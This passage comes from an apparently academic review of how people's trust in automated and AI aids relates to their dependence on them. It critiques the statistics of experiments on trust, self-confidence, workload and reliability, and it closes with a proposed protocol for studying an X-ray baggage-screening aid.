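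John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, followed operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant over time. A model that combined their changing trust and self-confidence with each operator's bias for or against automation explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. These figures are much higher than Patton's 2% but are not comparable with it, because the model accounts for the biases of people like Ben, which are part of the unexplained variation in a correlation between people. The model also includes self-confidence, and time-series models of this type can use past behaviour to predict later behaviour, so habit may account for some of the fit. The results therefore do not show how much trust would explain by itself.

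Pooling groups can reverse the direction of a correlation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants. Within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

This is mathematically possible if the groups with higher average trust also followed the AI much more. But for groups of similar size, the highest and lowest averages would have to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart on both measures, even if the groups' averages on the two measures were perfectly correlated. Different explanations rarely have an effect that large, so a mistake in the scoring or reporting seems more likely. Neither the positive nor the negative figures should carry much weight.

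*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same numbers but calls the rating "subjective reliance" instead of trust. A reviewer who collected correlations by searching for "trust" would find the 0.425 in one paper but miss it in the other.

### Differences between conditions

Researchers can also compare average trust and average dependence across conditions, for example with a more reliable and a less reliable aid. In the six studies of this kind that Patton found, both rose with the aid's reliability. Patton and Wickens add that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the review, explain that this is a comparison of effect sizes.

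An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it also depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose a better aid raises trust by 1 point on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 point, and agreement by 8 percentage points with a standard deviation of 16. The effect sizes are 1.0 and 0.5, so trust appears to have risen twice as much. If half the variance in agreement came from having too few cases, removing that half would cut the standard deviation to about 11 points and raise the second effect size to 0.7. Some of the difference that Patton and Wickens found could therefore come from noisier measures of behaviour.

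*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six papers, describes a similar pattern. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), dependence fell less than trust ratings after the AI made errors. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected stated trust more than it affected behaviour. Fike and colleagues calculated no correlations, and most of the papers they reviewed did not measure how behaviour changed after errors, so the review is supporting evidence at best.

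Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found the opposite. Their participants identified colours with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Dependence followed the aid's reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups at any stage. Trust may have changed too slowly to keep up, as in Lee and Moray's account of trust over time. A researcher who used trust ratings to monitor these participants would have missed a large change in their dependence on the aid.

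Spillner and colleagues also found that trust ratings and dependence did not always vary together. The two-step workflow increased over-dependence but had no general effect on trust. People who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others did, yet followed its advice about as often.

A correlation across people between trust ratings and dependence cannot explain why dependence differs between conditions. In Pharmer and colleagues' study, students followed Caskade's advice in 81% of easy encounters, 73% of moderate ones and 64% of difficult ones, where Caskade made more errors. The researchers infer that the errors reduced trust, which in turn reduced dependence. That may be true, but each student rated trust only once, after all 40 encounters, so we don't know whether trust was lower during the difficult ones. A separate trust rating for each level of difficulty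 would have tested this directly.

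## What besides trust decides whether people depend on an aid?

A person who trusts an aid may still leave it off because she expects to do better alone. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise work by hand. An operator who rates her trust at 60 out of 100 should use the automation if she rates her self-confidence at 50, but not if she rates it at 70. Operators' biases for or against automation shift this threshold, so one person might switch it on when her trust is 5 points below her self-confidence, and another only when it is 15 points above.

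### Trust minus self-confidence

Patton tested the rule in three experiments in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the first, about 150 students dispatched full trucks while also matching barcodes on packages. The aid flashed a reminder when a truck was full, and got 13 of every 15 trucks right. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose whether to have it for the next block of trials. They chose once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

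Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups, and was highest among students who never chose the aid and lowest among those who chose it twice.

Taken literally, though, the rule fits these results poorly. Students' self-confidence was on average about a point higher than their trust, yet more than half of them chose the aid at each level of difficulty. The two ratings may not be comparable, since trust was measured with four questions and self-confidence with one, so a 6 on one scale need not mean the same as a 6 on the other. It is safer to ask whether people use the aid more when their trust is higher relative to their self-confidence, and in this experiment they did.

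In the second experiment, 50 people looked for one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 moving ships, and an aid could highlight suspicious ones. Use of the aid correlated with trust at 0.25 and with the gap between trust and self-confidence at 0.27. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and with 50 people the true correlations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, but Patton treats the results as support for the rule.

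The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and gave clearer results.

| Ships on screen | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Chose the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.18 | 83% |

When trust and self-confidence were about equal, people chose the aid a little less than half the time, much as the rule predicts. Nearly all the change in the gap between the two came from self-confidence, because trust hardly moved. Across all blocks in which people had a choice, use correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at −0.28 and with the gap at 0.32. The gap therefore predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone, and about 90% of the variation in use remained unexplained. Patton also asked people directly whether the automation was better than they were at the task.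 This question is close to the comparison in Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, and the answers predicted use no better (0.24).

In all three experiments, people rated their trust and self-confidence after making their choices. Someone who left the aid off and did well might have become more self-confident as a result, so the ratings may partly reflect the choices they are supposed to explain.

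Self-confidence is also a poor guide to ability. In the third experiment, it correlated with unaided accuracy at only 0.34. In the second, people's unaided accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their use of the aid (0.007), so those who most needed help were no more likely to ask for it.

The rule has less support when the advice appears whether or not people want it. Patton reports that Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that trust was related to dependence on such an aid but self-confidence was not. In a tracking task, Williams and colleagues (2023) found that higher trust went with more use of the automation when people's self-confidence was high, but the relationship was weaker when it was low. Subtracting one rating from the other cannot capture this pattern.

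The order in which people learn a task may matter too. In the warehouse experiment, students who first worked by hand later chose the aid more often than those who started with it. The average gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03), so it cannot explain the difference. Patton suggests that the aid's benefit was more obvious to people who had already struggled without it.

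### Workload

A busy person may have to depend on an aid regardless of trust. Suppose the baggage aid clears 144 bags, and a screener needs 10 seconds to examine each one herself. If the queue leaves her 12 minutes, she can examine 72 of them and has to accept the aid's verdict on the rest. If the queue grows and she has only 6 minutes, she has to accept its verdict on 108.

People may also accept advice to save effort, even when they could manage without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper on aid reliability and task difficulty, notes that people often choose to rely on flawed automation to save mental resources for other tasks.

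The experimental evidence is mixed. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on an always-present aid when the work was harder, and two that suggest the opposite. Three other studies measured trust as well:

| Study | What happened under higher workload |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Yang (2017) | Trust and reliance did not change, but people looked at the automated task less |
| Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) | Trust fell, and people looked at the automated task less |
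| Chien and colleagues (2019) | Trust and compliance rose, but reliance fell |

In Karpinsky and colleagues' study, people who trusted the automation less also watched it less, presumably because they were too busy. This result is the most difficult to square with using monitoring to measure trust, because people who trust automation less should watch it more.

Patton's experiments suggest that people's use of an aid depends on which task becomes harder. In the warehouse, harder barcodes reduced students' accuracy with the trucks from 63% to 57%, but did not significantly change how often they chose the aid. The aid helped only with the trucks, so students may not have connected it with their trouble with the barcodes. Their self-confidence about the trucks did not fall significantly either.

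People used the aid more when the aided task became harder. In the second experiment, use rose from 52% with 5 ships to 63% with 20. This evidence is weak because the difference across all four numbers of ships was not significant, and Patton then compared only the two extremes. The third experiment provides much stronger evidence, with use rising from 45% with 2 ships to 78% with 15. The number of ships still predicted use after a statistical model accounted for self-confidence, but people's own ratings of workload and difficulty did not improve the prediction.

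In the second experiment, the aid also got worse as ships were added, highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% with 20. Using it more was still sensible, because people's own performance fell too and the aid's benefit did not differ significantly between the easy and hard trials.

### Control over when the aid starts

People may depend on automation differently when they start it themselves. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators who each completed four five-minute trials. In each trial, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and dealt with communications, all at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they wanted, and received a prompt suggesting this if their performance on a task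 fell below a set level.

Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their scores on Jian's scale after each trial predicted how long they used it. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. The type of task made a large difference to whether they started the automation without a prompt:

| Task | Trials in which aviators started the automation themselves |
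|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Monitoring a system | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Automation probably saved the most effort on resource management and tracking because those tasks need continuous attention. Aviators rated their workload higher when they accepted a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they did not (15.9). Using the automation for longer improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

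Ranes and colleagues emphasise that time spent using the automation was more strongly related to starting it oneself (a coefficient of 0.31) than to accepting a prompt (0.19), and they conclude that operators' sense of control plays a critical role. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not assign aviators to start the automation themselves or wait for a prompt. Aviators presumably started it on the tasks where they most wanted help. Prompts also appeared only after performance had dropped, when less of the five minutes was left, so automation that began after a prompt would tend to run for a shorter time even if control had no effect. The two coefficients are also not clearly different, since their standard errors imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the estimates are independent.

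A better test would start the automation at the same moment for everyone, with half the aviators pressing the button and the computer starting it for the rest. A larger study is also needed to check the finding that trust was not linked to use. With only 17 people, the correlation between average trust and average use would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, and most of the correlations in Patton's review are well below that.

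### Risk

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with a car that drove itself along a motorway. They could watch YouTube videos on the way, but remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. The first drive was in sunshine. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. (Everyone got the full amount in the end.)

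| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and both kinds of behaviour changed together, all by a large amount. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to risk, because a car that swerves also drives worse, and people who see it swerve have good reason to think less of it even on a sunny day.

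The third drive supports this suspicion. It had no added rain or financial penalty, but the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust fell by 34% between the first two drives. The comparison is rough because the swerves in the third drive were much more severe, but bad driving can evidently lower trust that much without any change in the weather or the pay.

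The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their findings, because trust usually grows with use. Boredom with the videos could have contributed to the findings by making people look at the road more.

A driver who looks up from a video to check on an automated car is doing much the same as a screener who re-examines a cleared bag, so it is reasonable to expect people to check advice more when an error would be serious. It is less clear that they should follow the advice less. A nervous driver can take the wheel and do something she has done for years, but a screener who rejects a clearance has to search the bag, and one who rejects an alarm may let a weapon through. If both kinds of error become twice as serious, the best decision under the cost threshold for acting on alarms stays the same.

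Studies have given inconsistent results on whether risk affects how much people depend on advice. Ebinger and colleagues mention a decision task in which people depended less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions had worse consequences, and a study of navigation advice in which higher risk made no such difference. Researchers could separate the effect of risk from that of reliability by giving two groups the same advice, with the same errors, and varying only what participants stand to lose.

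### An aid that gets better or worse

An aid's reliability can itself affect what people do, and changing that reliability while people use the aid is a good way to find out whether trust is involved. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people judge whether images made of small squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An aid gave a recommendation for each of 300 images. For one group its reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust after every ten images, but never learned which answers were right.

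Trust fell in both groups. The people whose aid improved trusted it less and less, even as their own accuracy rose with the aid's. In a second experiment, people whose aid started at 70% trusted it more as it improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used a very unreliable aid. That may be right, but because the 70% group was in a separate experiment, people were not randomly assigned to start at 50% or 70%. The 70% group also trusted its aid less at the start than the 50% group did, which is odd if a better start explains the later rise in trust.

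Without feedback, people can judge an aid only by how often it agrees with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect aid on 70% of the images and with one that guesses on 50%, so a 50-point improvement in the aid's accuracy raises agreement by only 20 points. For someone who is right 55% of the time, agreement rises by only 5 points. If people with higher self-confidence were also better at the task, this may be why changes in reliability affected their trust more. The calculation is approximate because the recommendation, which participants saw before the image, may have influenced their judgement.

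Rittenberg and colleagues did not record dependence, so they could only infer it from accuracy. Holland and colleagues therefore used a two-step workflow in the similar experiment mentioned earlier, and analysed data from 80 people. Self-confidence stayed flat, as trust did. The switch rate rose by an estimated 2 percentage points per block for people whose aid improved and fell by an estimated 3 for those whose aid got worse. Over the whole experiment, that is a rise of about 10 points and a fall of about 15, while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

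The difference between the two trends was highly significant, but neither trend was significant on its own (*p* = 0.15 for the rise and 0.05 for the fall). The experiment therefore shows that dependence developed differently in the two groups, but the rise is too uncertain to conclude that people came to depend more on an aid that improved.

Lee and Moray's rule does not explain the difference, because trust and self-confidence both stayed the same on average. Holland and colleagues take the difference as evidence that dependence can change independently of trust. It could have arisen even if nobody noticed that the aid had changed. Suppose people's first answers are right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its advice 50% of the time if their first answer is wrong but only 30% of the time if it is right, because they feel surer of their right answers.

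| | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the first answer is wrong | 30% | 100% |
| Switch rate | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36% | 50% |

The switch rate rises by 14 points even though nobody has changed how they treat advice. A more reliable aid disagrees with people mostly when they are wrong, which is when they are most willing to switch. Holland and colleagues could check this by calculating switch rates separately for right and wrong advice. If both rates stayed constant as reliability changed, the participants had probably not adjusted to the aid.

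Feedback did not make trust follow reliability either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran a similar experiment with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every image. Trust still did not change over the six blocks, while performance followed the aid's reliability. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks because the reported test seems to treat each person's blocks as if they came from different people.

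### Does reliability work through trust?

Other researchers have found that trust does help explain why people depend more on a reliable aid. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of reliability on dependence into a part that passes through trust and a part that does not.

Suppose people use either an aid that is right 60% of the time or one that is right 90% of the time. With the better aid, average trust is 1 point higher on a seven-point scale and the agreement rate is 20 percentage points higher. Among people with equally reliable aids, those whose trust is 1 point higher agree with the advice 8 percentage points more often. Then

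effect through trust = 1 × 8 = 8 points

remaining direct effect = 20 − 8 = 12 points

An analyst would say that trust partly mediates the effect of reliability and accounts for 40% of it.

In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015), Chancey applied this method to 44 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. Each person used a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable version. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not its effect on how quickly they reacted. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others, and trust did not mediate the effects of this difference.

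Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust mediates the effect of reliability on dependence only when people have a clear choice about whether to depend on the system and depending on it involves some risk. These conditions could explain why trust matters in some experiments and not in others. Patton reports that trust mediated the effect in Chancey and colleagues' study and in one by Hussein and colleagues (2020), in which people supervised a swarm of robots.

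These findings count against the view that trust is irrelevant, but they do not show that it causes dependence. The researchers controlled how reliable each system was, so they can attribute changes in trust and behaviour to reliability. They did not control how much each person trusted the system, so the second step of the analysis, from trust to behaviour, rests on a correlation that something else could explain.

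Perceived reliability may also affect whether people depend on an aid. Suppose trust has no effect on behaviour, but each 1-point rise in perceived reliability on a seven-point scale raises agreement by 20 percentage points. The better aid raises perceived reliability by 1 point. Trust rises point for point with perceived reliability, but other personal differences account for half the variation in trust among people using the same aid. Among them, someone whose trust is 1 point higher will on average perceive reliability as only half a point higher, and so will agree 10 percentage points more often. The analysis then attributes 1 × 10 = 10 of the 20 points to trust, even though raising trust without changing perceived reliability would not affect agreement.

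Timing is another difficulty, since people may adjust a trust rating given at the end to match what they have done. Chancey avoided the most obvious form of this problem by measuring trust halfway through the session, but a habit of following the system in the first half could still have raised both the trust rating and later agreement. Chancey also notes that several studies that accounted for timing found no mediation.

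Holland and colleagues' experiment seems to conflict with the mediation studies. If changing reliability doesn't change average trust, then reliability has no effect on behaviour through trust, however strongly trust influences behaviour. The size of the change may explain the conflict. Chancey's participants used two systems whose reliability differed by 30 points. That difference was much easier to notice than the changes in Holland and colleagues' experiment, which were 10 points at a time and came without feedback.

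### "Guides, but does not determine"

Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not determine, reliance", using "reliance" in the broad sense of dependence. The second half of the claim, that trust does not determine dependence, is well supported. People in Patton's third experiment used the aid far more with 15 ships than with 2, although their trust stayed almost the same. The low average correlation between trust and dependence also supports it.

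The first half is plausible but much less certain. It fits the mediation studies and the low trust of the students who never chose the warehouse aid. But none of these experiments changed trust while keeping perceived reliability, workload and self-confidence the same. The claim as worded is also hard to refute, because any positive correlation below 1 is consistent with it.

Under Lee and Moray's rule, raising trust should mainly affect people whose trust is just below their self-confidence, a more precise claim that researchers could test.

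## How should a study measure all three without one distorting another?

To test a claim like that, researchers need to measure trust, perceived reliability and dependence in the same people, but each measurement may affect the next. A screener who has just rated her trust in an aid at 3 out of 7 may check its next alarm more carefully. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. People who answer questions about a behaviour, or about their attitude to it, sometimes behave differently afterwards.

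### Does asking about trust change what people do?

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked for this effect in 149 people who solved picture puzzles with an AI's help. Each puzzle showed five pictures of coloured shapes, and people had to find the one that broke a hidden rule. The researchers told everyone that the AI was right 80% of the time. This was true during practice, but the AI was always right in the 50 test puzzles. Some people rated their trust before the first 30 test puzzles, others rated it before the last 20, and a control group of 23 never did. Those who rated their trust answered either a single question or Jian's 12-item scale.

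The researchers did not find that asking people about trust changed how much they depended on the AI. People agreed with the AI more after a late questionnaire than after an early one, but agreement also rose in the control group, so practice probably explains the difference.

The study's manuscript in Schrills's dissertation, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (2025), gives group averages that show how large an effect this null result can rule out. When the first 30 puzzles began, 59 people had rated their trust and 90 had not. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect), averaged 74.7% in the group that had rated their trust and 76.5% in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.5 points lower to 4.8 points higher in the group that had rated their trust. A fall of 10 points is therefore unlikely,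 but the result is compatible with a fall of 5 points.

Effects of that size are realistic. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which would be about 5 points here. Those tests asked people what they intended or expected to do, not how much they trusted a machine. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.07 in studies that measured attitudes. In a commentary on the 2015 review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using the effect in public health was limited. A study with two groups needs about 270 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, and about 3,200 in each for an effect of 0.07.

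The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the correlations between trust and dependence "notably low". But the manuscript reports 0.45 for the single question and 0.42 for the longer scale, well above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review.

Schrills and colleagues also conclude that the reliability stated in the instructions predicted dependence better than trust did. People agreed with the AI 78% of the time on average, close to the stated 80%. But everyone was given the same figure, so it cannot explain why some people agreed more than others. The standard deviation between people was 18 points. If everyone had tried to follow the AI 80% of the time, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 7.

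The regression behind this conclusion is also flawed because the researchers forced the line to start at 80% agreement for someone with a trust score of zero. Average agreement was 78%, so the line would be almost flat even if trust and agreement were perfectly correlated. A better test would tell one group that the AI was right 70% of the time and another that it was right 90%.

### Design choices and their costs

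Researchers who ask about trust only at the end avoid influencing the behaviour, but the behaviour may influence the answers. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, 22 asked only at the end and 13 asked after every trial. Kohn and colleagues recommend asking about a person's general tendency to trust before the interaction, and about trust itself during or after it. Asking once in the middle is a reasonable compromise, because researchers can then compare the answers with what people do next. A control group that answers the questions only at the end would show whether asking earlier changed anything.

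The two-step workflow has a similar drawback. It shows whether advice changed someone's mind, but committing to an answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat it. Spillner and colleagues found more over-dependence with this workflow. It also differs from most real use. In all seven studies of working prototypes in Vereschak and colleagues' survey, participants saw the recommendation immediately.

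Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to consider several workflows and choose one that suits the research question. Later studies have moved strongly towards two steps, with 20 of the 22 reviewed by Raees and Papangelis using them, compared with 14 in the earlier survey of 83 papers. The difference is partly because Raees and Papangelis included only studies that scored appropriate reliance, and several of those scores need a first answer. A researcher who wants the switch rate but doubts that the workflow is realistic can add a one-step group and compare agreement rates.

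Feedback after every case teaches people how reliable an aid is, but it can also make their estimates change sharply after each error and improve their own skill at the task. Without feedback, they have to judge the aid mostly by whether it agrees with them. Immediate feedback was the most common choice in Vereschak and colleagues' survey, although a lender or a doctor may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. A study can give feedback during practice and withhold it during the main task, so that people form an estimate but don't change it after every case.

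Stakes matter because trust, as Lee and See define it, involves possible harm. Only 20 of the survey's 65 quantitative studies had real consequences, such as money or a delay after a wrong answer, and 48 had imagined ones. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Vereschak and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an imagined situation engages people enough for them to behave realistically.

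Real stakes affect dependence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* found in experiments that monetary incentives made people more likely to override an AI's advice. A study without money may therefore overestimate how often people will follow advice when mistakes have consequences. Studies can also use stakes other than bonuses. In an experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption (2025)*, workers who categorised images with an AI's help could earn a second job offer, based partly on an assessment by a real HR specialist.

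The aid must also be suitably accurate. Vereschak and colleagues suggest that a study is more likely to be measuring distrust if the aid's accuracy is below about 60% to 70%, although they expect this threshold to be higher in fields such as medicine. Suppose a screener is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is right 65% of the time, she will be right in about two thirds of their disagreements and could sensibly ignore it. If it is right 98% of the time, she will be right when it is wrong on only about 3 bags in 200, so following it blindly is nearly the best she can do. With the baggage aid's 84% accuracy, this rises to about 26 bags in 200.

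Vereschak and colleagues also advise controlling people's initial expectations, for example by stating the aid's accuracy. The results from the picture puzzles are a reason for caution, because people who try to match their behaviour to the stated figure may pay less attention to how well the aid performs.

### How many cases does a behavioural score need?

Samples in human-computer interaction research are often small, and Vereschak and colleagues recommend using more participants. More participants make an average more precise, but making each person's score more reliable requires more cases per person.

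Let *p* be the average agreement rate, σ the standard deviation of people's true agreement rates, and *R* the measurement reliability the researcher wants. The number of cases each person needs is

*n* = [*R* / (1 − *R*)] × [*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²] / σ²

Spillner and colleagues' results suggest a *p* of about 0.73 and a σ of about 0.05. For a measurement reliability of 0.8, this gives

*n* = 4 × (0.1971 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 = 311

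At 20 seconds per case, that would take about 1 hour 45 minutes. The answer depends heavily on how much people really differ:

| Standard deviation of true agreement rates | Cases for a reliability of 0.7 | Cases for 0.8 | Cases for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 182 | 311 | 701 |
| 0.10 | 44 | 75 | 168 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 31 | 70 |

*More Isn't Always Better (2026)*, a study of advice from several AIs at once, gave each participant 50 cases. If participants' true agreement rates varied as little as in the first row, their agreement scores would have a reliability of only about 0.39. If the standard deviation of those true rates were 0.10, the reliability would be 0.73.

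Like the earlier correction for 15 decisions, the formula assumes that cases are equally easy and independent. It also assumes that people's tendencies stay the same throughout. With the earlier mix of easy and hard cases, about 250 cases would be enough instead of 311. If people followed or rejected advice in streaks, they would need to judge more cases, because each decision would add less new information.

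Schrills's data show how quickly a score can become reliable when people differ more. Lasting differences between people accounted for 71% of the variation in agreement across the two blocks of puzzles. The Spearman-Brown formula, which *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering (2020)* gives for combining two halves of a test, puts the measurement reliability of both blocks together at about

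2 × 0.71 / (1 + 0.71) = 0.83

That reliability, from only 50 puzzles, is higher than the measure in the first row of the table would reach with 300 cases. But the AI was always right, so people who were good at the puzzles agreed with it even if they ignored it. Part of what this score reliably measured was probably skill at the puzzles.

Another way to reduce the number of cases is to concentrate on disagreements, since bags that everyone judges correctly provide little information about dependence. Spillner and colleagues' figures suggest an average switch rate of 35% and a true standard deviation of about 0.18. If those figures hold for screening, 24 disagreements would be enough for a measurement reliability of 0.8. A screener who is right 80% of the time should disagree with the baggage aid on more than that, about 59 of the 200 bags.

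Using only bags on which people are likely to disagree with the aid would distort perceived reliability. The aid is right on 168 of the 200 bags (84%), but on only about 34 of the 59 disagreements (57%). People who saw only those bags would have good reason to think the aid was poor.

A safer method is to remove the easiest bags after a pilot study while keeping the aid right on 84% of the rest. If people's unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, they would disagree with the aid on about 73 bags instead of 59. However, the aid would look more useful than it is in ordinary work, because people would need more help.

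### A protocol for the 200-bag aid

The following study uses 600 people with basic training in reading X-ray images. Each person sees the 200 bags in two blocks of 100, with 20 banned items in each block. In each block, the aid raises an alarm on 28 bags and clears the other 72, and it is right on 84 of the 100.

| Stage | What people do | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Judge 40 other bags with the aid, seeing the correct answer after each | Previous screening experience, answers |
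| First 100 bags | Give a first answer, see the advice, look again if they wish, give a final answer | Both answers, time taken, second looks, advice and truth |
| Halfway questions | 400 people rate their trust and estimate reliability; 200 answer questions about the screen layout | Ratings and estimates |
| Second 100 bags | As before | As before |
| Final questions | Everyone rates trust and estimates reliability, then learns the results | Ratings, estimates and payment |

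People start with £8 and lose 15p for each banned item they let through and 5p for each needless search. They would lose £2.40 by always following the aid, £6 by clearing every bag and £8 by searching every bag. The aid is therefore worth using, but people can still keep more by catching its mistakes.

The halfway questions have to measure trust and perceived reliability separately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making (2022)* includes six trust statements and a separate question about the AI's accuracy. Two of the statements, "I trust the AI" and "I have confidence in the advice given by the AI", suit this study if the researchers replace "AI" with "aid". Others, about competence and consistent behaviour, are closer to perceived reliability.

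People then estimate how many of every 100 flagged bags contain a banned item, how many of every 100 cleared bags contain none, and how many of their own first answers out of every 100 are right. Half answer the trust questions before making these estimates, and half answer them afterwards. If trust ratings are lower among those who have just estimated the aid's accuracy, the estimates are distorting the ratings. The final questions include Jian's full scale, scored with separate averages for trust and distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

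For every bag, the researchers log whether the person followed or overrode the advice and whether the advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* records the same four outcomes, which it calls correct adherence, corrective override, detrimental adherence and detrimental override. Here the researchers should also keep the person's first answer and separate alarms from clearances, so they can calculate a switch rate for each.

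Three manipulations, each applied to a random half of the participants, test whether the constructs can move separately:

| Manipulation | What it should change first | What may change as a result | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right on 38 or 28 of the 40 practice bags | Perceived reliability | Trust and switch rate | People's unaided accuracy |
| People read that the aid's maker earns more for speed or for safety | Trust | Switch rate | Perceived reliability |
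| People must type a reason for overruling the aid, or need not | Switch rate | Nothing else | Trust and perceived reliability |

The second manipulation copies Ruth's situation, in which trust depends on more than accuracy. People might infer from the story about speed that the aid makes more mistakes, so a pilot study should check this first. The third is a mild version of the rule that made Jill follow an aid she disliked. Because two of the manipulations mislead people about the aid, the researchers should explain them at the end.

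The researchers should first compare switch rates in the second block between the 400 people who answered the trust questions halfway and the 200 who did not. This comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If the groups differ, the researchers should treat the second-block results of the 400 with caution and rely more on those of the other 200.

Next, the researchers estimate how much each manipulation changed each measure. The strongest evidence that trust differs from perceived reliability would be that the maker's story clearly changed trust but barely changed the reliability estimates. Similarly, if the typing rule changed only switch rates, that would distinguish dependence from both. A non-significant result does not show that a measure stayed the same, so the researchers should also report the effect's 95% interval. With 200 people in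 each half, that interval extends about 0.2 standard deviations either way even when the estimated effect is zero.

Researchers should then calculate how closely the measures correlate after allowing for random error. To estimate the error in the switch rate, they can calculate each person's rate separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered bags and correlate the two. *The Illusion of Robustness (2026)*, which studies how unstable language models' answers are, repeats this with many random splits so that the result does not depend on one division. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.60. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a measurement reliability of 0.75 for the full switch rate. If trust has a measurement reliability of 0.9 and correlates with the switch rate at 0.30, the earlier correction raises that correlation to 0.37. If the corrected correlation and its interval are both well below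 1, that would suggest that trust and the switch rate are distinct.

A confirmatory factor analysis could also test whether three factors fit the data better than one or two. But ratings, percentages and logged decisions are different kinds of data, and they may form separate factors for that reason alone. The manipulations are less affected by this problem, because a difference in format cannot explain why the maker's story changes one measure and the typing rule changes another.

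Finally, the researchers can test whether trust ratings taken halfway through predict switch rates in the second block among people with the same first-block switch rate, reliability estimates and self-confidence. Including first-block behaviour reduces the risk of mistaking habit for an effect of trust.
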